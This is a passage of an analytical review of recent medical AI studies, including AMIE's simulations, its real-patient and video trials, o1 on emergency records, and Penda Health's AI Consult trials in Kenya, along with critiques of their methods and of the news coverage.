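Google's team responded by recreating the three-visit study without any people. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the patients in all 100 scenarios and rated the consultations. Three LLMs played the doctor: Gemini 1.5 Flash, the same model with AMIE's medical training, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each ran with a basic prompt alone, with the Dialogue Agent's routine (planning, drafting and editing each reply), with the Mx Agent (which writes the treatment plans), or with both. The table shows the percentage of 300 visits in which Gemini 2.5 Flash,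 as the judge, rated the management plan favourably.

| Parts added to the LLM | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Flash with AMIE's training | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 70 | 95 |
| Reply routine | 82 | 76 | 95 |
| Mx Agent | 80 | 79 | 95 |
| Both | 79 | 72 | 94 |

The version that competed with the doctors had AMIE's training and both added parts. It scored 72%, no better than Gemini 1.5 Flash and far below Gemini 2.5 Flash, both of which were given the same basic prompt.

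The medical training made the LLM better at taking a history. With both parts in place, for example, the share of visits in which the judge gave a favourable rating for asking about family history rose from 85% to 90%. But the judge rated the trained model's management plans lower in every row of the table. Google's team acknowledged these losses and said it chose the trained version because good conversation was crucial for a study with actors.

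In the supplement, Google's team also writes that combining the Mx Agent and the reply routine gave the best results on the vast majority of criteria. The team's tables don't support this for the trained model. With both parts, it scored highest or tied for highest on eight of the 25 criteria, while with the Mx Agent alone it did so on 17. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The trained model with both parts did match or beat the trained model with neither on 24 criteria, so the additions were useful, but using both may not be better than using the Mx Agent alone.

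There is reason for caution about this experiment because Gemini 2.5 Flash rated its own consultations, and its ratings may have been biased toward its own style. It also had no access to guidelines when rating, so the team left out the criteria on following guidelines, which was one of AMIE's main strengths against the PCPs.

A separate test of the Mx Agent partly fills this gap. For the 20 development scenarios, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose between the agent's plan and one written by clinicians. It chose the agent's plan 82% of the time when the agent used simple reasoning and no guidelines, 84% with a fixed reasoning structure, and 94% with the four drafts and guidelines added. Any bias towards LLM writing would affect all three versions, so the increase suggests that the drafts and guidelines helped, unless Gemini mostly favoured longer plans.

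The referee asked whether newer LLMs had already made AMIE obsolete. Google's team conceded that the results "challenge the strict necessity" of parts of AMIE's design, and said the study's lasting contribution was its method of evaluation. Wu concluded that better LLMs were the main source of improvement, which seems right for text conversations. The comparison with doctors still holds for the system as a whole, but it doesn't show that a medical AI needs AMIE's training or its two agents.

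Components added to an LLM can matter more when it has to respond immediately. Google's AI co-clinician, a newer system for video visits, pairs a "Talker" that speaks to the patient with a "Planner" that monitors the conversation. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reports that removing the Planner reduced the score for history-taking from 80 to 37 out of 100, and the score for handling warning signs from 67 to 18. This is probably because the Talker has little time to reason before it speaks, so a second agent helps it more than it would help a text model that can think first.

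### Two-year-old models and newer results

OpenAI released GPT-4o, which MIRA uses, on 13 May 2024 and updated it later. Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash on 14 May 2024 and began the three-visit study that November. Both models were about 25 months old when *Nature* published the papers. By then, Gemini 2.5 Pro had been out for more than a year and GPT-5 for ten months.

RxQA results from 2026 are consistent with a ceiling on scores. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* gives scores of 73.3% for the AI co-clinician and 72.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search. The article describes the test as 600 questions, but the doctors' scores it lists match those for the 300 American questions. On 300 questions, the two systems would differ by two answers. Neither beat GPT-5's earlier 76.3%, although GPT-5 was given the right drug label.

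The gap was wider when the systems had to write their own answers instead of choosing from four options. According to The Decoder, the AI co-clinician then scored 95.0% for quality, compared with 90.9% for GPT-5.4. This format is closer to how doctors look up a drug, and it doesn't force a choice between four imperfect options. But a quality score can give credit for a partly correct answer, so the 95.0% doesn't mean the system could now answer the questions it missed in the multiple-choice version.

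MIRA's published code should let researchers replace GPT-4o with a newer LLM and rerun the same 574 cases. AMIE's results make an improvement plausible, but they come from a different task. A newer LLM might interpret test results better and still miss a diagnosis because it didn't order the right test.

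## AMIE with real patients and on video

The AMIE studies described so far used actors or LLMs as patients. Google first tried AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice in Boston, where it took their histories by text chat before they saw a clinician. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) covers the results for 98 patients. The preprint came out in March 2026 and *The Lancet* published the study in October.

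The practice has about 40,000 patients and belongs to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, whose records also supplied MIRA's cases. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and many of its authors work for Google. The study took place only at this practice and had no comparison group, so every patient who took part chatted with AMIE.

### Who took part

Patients had booked an urgent care visit, which at this practice means a prompt appointment for a new problem. Clinic staff had already decided that these patients didn't need emergency care. Participants had to be adults with a single main complaint, speak English as their primary language and own a laptop or desktop computer. The researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. They paid each participant $25, then $50 when recruitment was slow.

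The practice had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, from April to November 2025. Of the patients invited, 140 agreed by phone, 114 started a chat and 100 finished it. Technical problems or departures from the protocol ended the study for 12 of the 14 who did not finish. The other two had come about a pregnancy and a mental health problem, although the clinic had booked them for something else.

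Two of the 100 then missed their appointments. One had got better, and the other was outside Massachusetts, so state law didn't allow her telehealth visit. Both saw a clinician later and came to no harm.

Older patients were underrepresented in the study. About half of the participants were under 50, whereas people over 60 made more than half of the practice's urgent care visits. The doctors who supervised the chats noticed that older patients often took longer, because they typed slowly and had long medication lists.

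Each chat took place up to five days before the appointment. AMIE asked about the patient's problem, summarised it so that the patient could correct any mistakes, and then named some possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The clinician received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also wrote a management plan, which the researchers kept for later analysis and did not show to the patient or the clinician.

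### What "no safety stops" means

A board-certified internist watched every chat live on a shared screen. Seven internists took turns, with instructions to interrupt if they saw any of the following:

- an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else
- serious distress caused by the chat
- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
- a request from the patient to stop

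None of the 100 completed chats met any of these criteria, so Brodeur and colleagues report zero safety stops. AMIE may still have made smaller mistakes, which the supervisor could correct when talking to the patient right after the chat, without recording a stop.

According to the preprint, supervisors made remarks of this kind to three patients. One supervisor asked about further symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient didn't have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE after it placed a past operation in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the version in *The Lancet*, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. The difference may come from what was counted as a correction.

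The wrong date was probably harmless. The preprint's other two remarks concerned emergencies, where a gap in AMIE's questions or advice could matter a great deal. A doctor was available to fill those gaps.

A hundred chats are also too few to rule out uncommon dangers. The 95% confidence interval for the share of chats that need to be stopped extends up to about 3.6%. A correction rate of six in 100 is compatible with a true rate from 2% to 13%.

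Brodeur and colleagues point out that patients knew a doctor was watching, which may have discouraged them from testing AMIE or arguing with it. No patient in the study had to go to an emergency department, so the study couldn't test whether this version would recognise one who did. The safety result applies to AMIE with a doctor watching the whole conversation, on patients whom clinic staff had already screened, so using AMIE unsupervised would require separate evidence.

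### How often AMIE had the right diagnosis

Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the patient's chart, including later tests and specialists' notes, and settled on a final diagnosis. Two of them then checked whether AMIE's list contained that diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Part of AMIE's list | Patients with the final diagnosis there | Share of 98 |
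|---|---|---|
| First entry | 55 | 56% |
| First three entries | 73 | 75% |
| First seven entries | 88 | 90% |

The 90% figure appears in the paper's abstract and is a reasonable measure for a clinician who wants a reminder of what to consider. A patient who looks only at the top of the list would find the right answer a little over half the time.

For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis. Many complaints went away by themselves, and the final diagnosis was the clinician's judgment. That clinician may have read AMIE's list beforehand, so some of the agreement could be due to AMIE's influence. The 46 patients with a confirming test provide a better check, and AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower for them, though not significantly.

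Brodeur and colleagues don't score the clinicians on the same scale. Doing so fairly would be hard, since the clinicians' own conclusions helped determine the final diagnosis.

The researchers also analysed the working list of diagnoses and their probabilities that AMIE kept during each chat. AMIE became more confident as a chat went on, but its confidence was unrelated to whether it was right. Correct final lists had often been correct early on, and further questions didn't help when the list was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the marking, so these details are less certain than the main results. Even so, AMIE's confidence isn't a good reason for a clinician to stop looking for other diagnoses.

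### Trust and the appointment itself

Patients filled in a standard questionnaire on attitudes to AI before the chat, after it and after the appointment. Their attitudes became more positive after the chat (p < 0.001) and stayed that way after the appointment. They saw AI as more useful and had fewer concerns about it.

Trust in AMIE itself was more mixed. Fewer than half of the patients felt that it would keep their information confidential, or that it was honest and trustworthy, but most would still have been happy to use it again. The patients also rated the conversations lower than the doctors who read the transcripts did, and lower than actors had in earlier AMIE studies. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the limits of testing with actors, which is a good reason to be careful with the actors' ratings in the three-visit study.

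The second questionnaire came after the supervising doctor had spoken to the patient, and that conversation may account for part of the change in attitudes.

The effect on appointments is harder to measure because clinicians returned the survey for only 60 of the 98 visits. For 16 of those, they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. For the other 44, they found it helpful in 33 and unhelpful in four, and they rated it somewhat harmful in one. In 25 visits, they thought the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did.

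In interviews, the ten clinicians with the most study patients described AMIE's notes as comparable to those of a third-year medical student. They said patients arrived with their thoughts in order, which left more of the appointment for discussion and advice. But some clinicians disliked receiving the notes outside their normal preparation time because they ended up reviewing the same patient more than once.

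Google's announcement of the *Lancet* paper, Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026), leads with this part of the results. The evidence hardly supports a stronger word than "suggests", because the clinicians were comparing these visits with their memory of others, and patients who volunteer for such a study may be better prepared anyway.

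A trial in China illustrates what a comparison group can add. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes PreA, a chatbot that took histories before specialist visits at two centres. The trial randomised 2,138 people. Doctors spent an average of 3.14 minutes with patients who had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes with those who hadn't used it. Patients who had used it also rated communication with the doctor higher, at 3.99 against 3.44 out of 5.

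PreA saved each doctor more than a minute, but patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so their total time went up. Neither figure is available from the Boston study. The Chinese results may not apply in Boston, because a four-minute consultation is very short by American standards.

### Why the clinicians' plans were more practical

Eight internists, three per patient, compared AMIE's plans with those the clinicians had entered in the patients' charts. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnosis lists or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but they rated the clinicians' plans higher for practicality (p = 0.003) and cost-effectiveness (p = 0.004).

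The researchers tried to hide who had written what, but the blinding worked only partly. Gemini 2.5 Pro put all the plans into the same format, and the team cut both diagnosis lists to the length of the shorter one, which was usually the clinician's. Brodeur and colleagues report that raters correctly identified the source in 59% of cases. Raters guessed in only 84% of cases, so about 70% of their guesses were right, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

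These results are much less favourable to AMIE than those from the three-visit simulation, in which specialists judged its plans appropriate more often than the PCPs' at every visit. However, the conditions differed from the simulation's in several ways.

One was AMIE itself. The clinic version ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 chats, then on Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow. It had no special medical training, and Brodeur and colleagues don't describe a separate Mx Agent or a guideline library. Without guidelines to read, AMIE may have written less focused plans. The newer LLMs are unlikely to be the problem, since Gemini 2.5 Flash with a basic prompt easily beat the trained version of AMIE when Google reran the simulation without people.

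AMIE also had much less information than the clinicians in Boston. In the simulation, AMIE and the PCPs had worked from the same kind of text chat and received the same test results. In Boston, AMIE had only its chat, while the clinicians had the transcript of that chat, could examine the patient and could read years of medical records. For example, a clinician might hear that a coughing patient's lungs are clear, find a recent normal chest X-ray in the chart and recommend rest. Without either fact, AMIE could reasonably suggest an X-ray. Brodeur and colleagues similarly think AMIE was right to consider more diagnoses given how little information it had, and that this made its plans more expensive and less practical.

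So the study compared AMIE alone with clinicians who had AMIE's help. Of the 100 patients who finished the chat, 62 had appointments with senior physicians, 26 with residents and 12 with nurse practitioners.

The raters may have played a smaller part. The simulation's raters were specialists from two continents, while the eight in Boston were all internists, six of whom worked at the hospital where the study took place. Those six knew which tests are easy to arrange there, and they may have found a colleague's plan more practical simply because it was familiar. But all eight raters are also authors on the paper, so they had no obvious reason to mark AMIE down.

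None of the simulation's 15 questions about the plans concerned cost or practicality. The closest was whether a plan avoided inappropriate tests, and AMIE had no significant lead on that at any visit. AMIE may therefore have had the same weakness in the simulation, which didn't measure it.

The different questions could explain why AMIE did worse on cost and practicality, but not why its lead in appropriateness disappeared. The gap in information could explain both, so it is the most likely main cause. Google could test this by giving AMIE the charts and examination findings for the same patients and having new raters judge the plans. If the clinicians still did better, AMIE would need to get better at leaving things out of its plans.

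### AMIE on a video call

Part of that missing information is what a doctor sees and hears. On 11 August, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) announced a version of AMIE for video calls. Actors again played the patients in its main test.

*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes this version, which has three agents that use Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Talker, which handles the conversation, and the Planner work much as they do in Google's AI co-clinician. The third, the Perception Agent, is new. The Talker processes only the last five seconds of video so that it can reply quickly, and it could easily lose track of a cough from the start of the call. The Perception Agent processes a longer stretch and keeps a list of such signs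 for the other two.

All three work at the same time, which cut the average wait for a reply in simulated conversations from 21.4 seconds with the earlier design to 2.6 seconds.

Fifteen professional actors acted out 100 scenarios in three ways: on a video call with AMIE, in a text chat with AMIE, and on a video call with a PCP. The scenarios covered five areas, including heart and lung problems, abdominal complaints, and injuries to muscles and joints. In some, the patient's problem had already gone away and there was no disease to find. Of the 30 PCPs mentioned in the paper's abstract, ten consulted with the actors and the other 20 rated the consultations. The ten were board-certified in the United States and had an average of four and a half years' experience after residency. The raters' measures included a 20-point checklist written for each scenario.

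| Percentage of points or cases | AMIE on video | PCPs on video |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist overall | 83 | 68 |
| History-taking | 86 | 78 |
| Observation and examination | 74 | 47 |
| Clinical reasoning | 90 | 76 |
| Treatment planning | 79 | 67 |
| Communication | 85 | 68 |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 91 | 77 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, although the difference in diagnosis was only just significant (p = 0.039). When the raters counted the first three diagnoses, the scores were 98% and 90%, which was not a significant difference. The calls were about equally long, at roughly nine minutes.

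The largest gap was in examination. AMIE regularly asked patients to move a joint or press on their abdomen, while the PCPs relied more on questions. Nagda and colleagues think the doctors may have been following their habits from the clinic, where they would examine the patient in person. The checklists gave points for examining the patient, so a doctor who reached the right diagnosis without an examination still lost marks. AMIE still led across the other four parts of the checklist, averaging 85% to the PCPs' 72%.

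The study also addresses an objection to the earlier AMIE research, that text chat handicapped the doctors. Here they could see and hear their patients, and AMIE still did better. But because AMIE had no face on screen, the team asked the PCPs to turn their cameras off, which probably made it harder for them to build rapport. Even so, the actors leaned towards the PCPs on rapport and partnership, though not significantly. They preferred AMIE for assessing and explaining their condition.

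AMIE's synthetic voice also made it easy to recognise, so actors and raters usually knew when they were dealing with an AI system. This could have raised or lowered the ratings.

AMIE listed the right diagnosis first for 91% of these actors, compared with 56% of the Boston patients. The two studies used different versions of AMIE, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but better technology alone is unlikely to account for the 35-point gap. Each actor's scenario had a fixed answer and a script with the clues to it, while some of the Boston patients had complaints that never received a firm explanation.

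### What video adds to text

AMIE scored 83% on the checklists by video and 75% by text. Most of the gain came from observation and examination. Its diagnoses were about equally accurate in both formats, and its plans about equally appropriate.

Nagda and colleagues suggest that text consultations may already score close to the maximum on scenarios like these. They also cite research showing that a patient's history alone leads to the right diagnosis in most outpatient visits. Video might matter more when patients say one thing and show another, for instance if they name one medicine while holding up the bottle of another. The scenarios weren't designed to make a text consultation fail, so they couldn't show how often this happens.

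The benefit was clearer for the actors, who rated video higher than text for getting their concerns across (89% against 79%), convenience (88% against 71%) and feeling understood (90% against 81%). Showing a painful movement is easier than describing it in writing. Some actors preferred text for private subjects, especially if other people might overhear.

AMIE is poor at recognizing some movements on video. In separate automated tests with short clips, it scored 24% on tremor and 3% on nystagmus, a rapid, involuntary eye movement that can indicate a problem in the inner ear or brain. In one consultation, AMIE asked about a knee and didn't notice when the patient moved the wrong one. Raters also found that it sometimes failed to advise patients about warning signs.

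The main study probably understates such problems, because it included only signs that an actor can imitate. It left out skin conditions. Nagda and colleagues, whose work Alphabet also funded, say that the system isn't ready for use with patients.

### The nationwide trial

Google's next study is designed to include a comparison group, which the Boston study lacked. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced the study on 3 February with Included Health, an American healthcare provider. They planned to recruit consenting patients across the United States and compare care involving Google's AI with standard practice in virtual appointments. The study still needed an ethics board's approval when it was announced. According to Schaekermann, it had started by 17 June.

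The announced goal is to learn what the AI can and can't do with real patients and how helpful and safe it is. The announcement doesn't specify outcomes or the number of participants. Google doesn't appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

Measuring missed diagnoses, later emergency visits, unnecessary tests and clinicians' time would show whether AMIE improves care or only makes it look more thorough. Satisfaction surveys would mostly repeat the Boston findings. Virtual care also narrows the information gap between AMIE and clinicians, who can't physically examine the patient either. If AMIE's plans are still more expensive there, the lack of a physical examination will be a less convincing explanation.

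## AI tested on unedited emergency records and in Kenyan clinics

Two other studies tested AI under conditions that the MIRA experiment lacked. In one, published in *Science* on 30 April 2026, researchers gave an OpenAI model the emergency records of randomly chosen patients, as hospital staff had written them. In the other, Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, gave an AI tool to clinicians treating real patients.

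### Second opinions at three points in an emergency visit

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an early version of the *Science* paper by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, describes the experiment. The researchers picked 80 patients at random from a two-week period at Beth Israel Deaconess, the source of MIRA's cases. All were admitted from the emergency department to a general medical ward or the medical intensive care unit.

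The main model was o1, which OpenAI designed to work through a problem before answering. It received text from three points in each visit:

- **Triage:** the nurse's note, vital signs, age, sex, main complaint and a presumptive diagnosis
- **Emergency doctor's assessment:** the history, examination, test results, scan reports and the doctor's reasoning
- **Admission:** the notes of the team taking over, including its assessment and plan

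Two board-certified internists read the same text, and at each point they and o1 each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other internists had read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, to determine the final diagnosis. They counted a list as correct if it contained that diagnosis or one very close to it. The table shows the percentage of correct lists for the 79 patients in the early version.

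| Point in the visit | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8 | 54.4 | 48.1 |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6 | 60.8 | 50.6 |
| Admission | 79.7 | 75.9 | 68.4 |

The published paper covers 76 patients and gives similar triage scores of 67.1% for o1 and 55.3% and 50.0% for the doctors, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial* reports that with more information, o1 reached 82% and the doctors 70% and 79%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the same study, GPT-4o, the LLM in MIRA, did better than the doctors but worse than o1.

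The triage percentages correspond to 51 patients for o1 and 42 for the better doctor. Whether chance could explain this nine-patient lead depends on how often only one of the two succeeded. Under the paired test that Kather's team used, the lead would be significant if o1 alone succeeded on 12 patients and the doctor alone on 3 (p = 0.04), but not if those counts were 15 and 6 (p = 0.08).

The graders didn't know who had written each list, and software had put all the lists into the same format. When they tried to guess the source, both graders answered "can't tell" for about 84% of lists. But one correctly identified the source of 14.8% of all lists, so about nine in ten of this grader's guesses were right. The other grader's guesses were mostly wrong. The blinding seems to have worked for most lists, though perhaps not all.

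Medical Brief describes a patient with a blood clot in the lung whose symptoms were getting worse. The doctors thought the blood thinner was failing. The model's answer pointed to the patient's lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the lungs, and turned out to be correct.

### What unedited records add

Random selection includes patients whose illness was hard to identify at first, while MIRA's selection rules tended to exclude them. Even if a patient went to the ward with the wrong working diagnosis, o1 and the doctors had to find the right one. This may be why o1 scored only 82% with five attempts per patient, while MIRA diagnosed 88.9% of its patients correctly and normally gave a single answer.

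The records also came directly from the hospital's system, so OpenAI is less likely to have trained o1 on them than on a database open to researchers worldwide. This reduces one of the main doubts about MIRA's accuracy.

However, by the time of admission, o1 and the two internists could read the treating doctors' suspected diagnoses and plans in the unedited notes. Agreeing with a colleague who has examined the patient is easier than making a diagnosis from scratch, which may explain why the gap between o1 and the doctors narrowed. The triage result is more informative because only a nurse had assessed the patient by then. But unlike MIRA, o1 never had to decide what to ask or which tests to order.

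The comparison with doctors was also limited. In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, youcanknowthings objects that the headlines were based on two physicians who don't work in emergency medicine, doing a task that emergency doctors don't really do. Brodeur and colleagues partly accept this criticism, noting that emergency decisions are often about urgency, immediate treatment and where a patient should go next. MIRA's study had no emergency specialists either.

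Xing, who also commented on MIRA, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the paper doesn't analyse which patients o1 got wrong. He asked whether its errors were concentrated among older patients or those who don't speak English. The answer matters for safety, but o1 missed only 25 patients at triage, too few to say much about any one group.

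### Whether doctors use good advice

No treating doctor saw o1's lists, so the experiment couldn't show whether its advice would have changed anyone's care. The same paper includes earlier results for doctors working with GPT-4, which were mixed.

On five cases about patient management, doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 41%, compared with 34% for doctors using ordinary resources and 42% for GPT-4 alone. Xing takes this as a sign that doctors may defer to an AI system without thinking independently. On six diagnostic cases, however, doctors with GPT-4 seem to have ignored a lot of good advice, since they scored 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

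Adam Rodman, one of the paper's senior authors, said in an interview for Narang's *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026) that the most obvious use for this technology is to identify errors before they happen. Penda Health's tool, AI Consult, attempts to do this.

### How AI Consult works

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a supervised year of practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI Consult checks the officer's work during a visit.

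Each time the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions, the tool sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, which returns a coloured signal in under three seconds on average. Green means no concerns. Yellow means there is advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still reject the advice. In one example, a red warning led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

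AI Consult can't prescribe a drug or order a test itself. It also can't question the patient, so it depends on what the officer writes down.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. The comparison covers 57 officers with the tool and 49 without. The paper's abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579.

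A panel of 108 physicians who did not know about the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table covers the main part of the study, which began on 1 March. Its approximate error rates are calculated from the reductions Korom and colleagues report.

| Type of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
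|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) | 11 |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) | 18 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) | 14 |

All four reductions were statistically significant. Even with AI Consult, though, the raters found a treatment error in about half of the visits.

The raters saw only the notes, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. AI Consult encourages officers to write more, and by the end of the study the notes of officers who used it were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. An officer who asks about a cough but doesn't record the answer looks careless to a rater. This could explain part of the large reduction in history-taking errors, but it explains the drop in wrong diagnoses and inappropriate drugs less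 convincingly. Pairs of raters also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error.

Giving officers the tool wasn't enough by itself. During the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could easily be due to chance. Penda, which had already made the software faster, then coached the officers and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to about 20%. It stayed near 40% in the other group, where the software recorded warnings but didn't display them.

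Penda's staff called patients eight days after their visits. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group weren't feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). These data cover only about 38% of patients. Patients' reactions can also be misleading. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

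Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which AI Consult's advice caused harm. In each group, one patient died after the software produced relevant red warnings. In the group without the tool, the officer could not see the warnings. The patient in the other group was an infant with low oxygen, and it is unclear whether the officer saw the warnings, because red warnings did not yet appear reliably.

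OpenAI paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis, so an independent test was especially valuable.

### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

That test began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, as they report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and its results were published in *Nature Medicine* on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

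The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two Kenyan family physicians reviewed each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher, p = 0.13). This difference was not statistically significant, so the trial didn't show that AI Consult improved patients' outcomes.

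The raw rates slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted result favours AI Consult. This may be because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At Zimmerman, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and the others saw 401, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw comparison would make AI Consult look worse than it was. The adjustment is reasonable, but the results show no sign of a benefit without it.

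The trial did support the earlier finding about decisions. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI Consult. The odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher. Like the earlier study's ratings, these were based on the notes, so they have the same weakness.

The experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed 195 of the warnings completely, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 cases, so better use of the same warnings might have helped more patients.

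Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports on a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult and says she would have missed it on any other day. A child sent home with such a defect might seem fine two weeks later. But a single case can't show how often this happens.

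### From MIRA's accuracy to patients' health

The three systems did different jobs, so their scores don't belong on one scale.

| | MIRA | o1 | AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Simulated, from selected records | Randomly chosen past patients | Patients during their visits |
| Source of information | Its own questions and orders | Notes by hospital staff | Notes by the treating officer |
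| Output | A diagnosis and orders in a sandbox | Up to five diagnoses | Warnings |
| Possible effect on a patient | None | None | Only through the officer's decision |

MIRA had the broadest task, but only AI Consult could affect a patient's care. Neither study shows what would happen if an AI system placed orders for real patients.

The Kenyan results also show how a clear improvement in decisions can lead to a smaller improvement in patients' health. AI Consult prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits in the first study. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure, the tool would prevent between three and four failures per 1,000 patients. That is close to the trial's estimate of five, but the trial was designed to detect a reduction of ten.

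MIRA's lead of about ten percentage points in diagnosis could shrink in the same way, because many patients get the right treatment in time even if the first diagnosis is wrong. But MIRA's patients were ill enough to need a hospital bed, and serious outcomes are more common among such patients, so an effect would be easier to detect. A simple trial needs about 22,000 people to detect a one-quarter reduction in an outcome that affects 2% of patients, but only about 4,000 if the outcome affects 10%.

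## How doctors and researchers responded

Both teams said in their abstracts that they had run simulations. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* reports MIRA's lead over physicians in "simulations on real patient cases", and Saab and colleagues call AMIE's test a "virtual" examination. Both teams also want further research before anyone uses the systems in real care.

During peer review, Kather's team told the referees that it now presented MIRA as comparable to physicians, not superior. The team still wrote in the published abstract that MIRA "outperformed physicians in diagnostic accuracy". That is true of the doctors in the study, but the abstract doesn't mention that there were only ten.

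### How the simulation got lost in the news

The press release from Nature Asia never uses the words "simulated" or "simulation". It describes MIRA's record system as "isolated" and its patient as an AI agent, but also describes the test as using "real-world data" from more than 500 emergency cases. In medical research, "real-world data" covers any data from routine care, including old records, but a general reader could easily think MIRA had worked in an emergency department.

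TU Dresden's statement was clearer and mentions "retrospective simulations" in its first paragraph, but it later quotes Uwe Platzbecker, the head of University Hospital Dresden, praising MIRA's accuracy "in real patient cases". In a LinkedIn post that appears in OncoDaily's *Jorge Reis-Filho*, Kather reports "almost no severe errors" and doesn't mention the simulation. In Google's announcement, Schaekermann mentions patient actors and suggests only that AI "could someday support medical care".

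Most news outlets left the simulation out of the headline but mentioned it soon afterwards. The Financial Times story *AI medical tools match or surpass doctors for advice* describes the tests as "controlled simulations" in its third paragraph. The first sentence of pharmaphorum's *AI agents can beat doctors in clinical decision-making* mentions "virtual testing", and the first sentence of The Decoder's article mentions "simulated patient cases". The summary under Libertad Digital's *Dos nuevos modelos de IA logran igualar a los doctores* (2026) also mentions simulations. Two headlines did mention it. The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* continues "The catch: none of the patients were real." Khusainov's Russian headline, *ИИ-агент MIRA проверили в виртуальном отделении неотложной помощи* (2026), refers to a "virtual" emergency department.

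Errors spread more widely in the coverage than the caveat did. The press release wrongly attributes the 78.1% figure to six physicians instead of four specialists, and the Financial Times and The Next Web repeat the mistake. The Financial Times also gives MIRA's accuracy as 87.1% instead of 87.8%. Zhao's Chinese retelling of the Financial Times story, *《自然》刊登研究：AI在给出诊断和治疗决策可以媲美甚至超越医生*, repeats the 87.1% and changes the six physicians to six specialists. The Next Web describes the doctors in the AMIE study as British GPs, but only the guidelines were British. Khusainov reports both groups of doctors in the MIRA study correctly.

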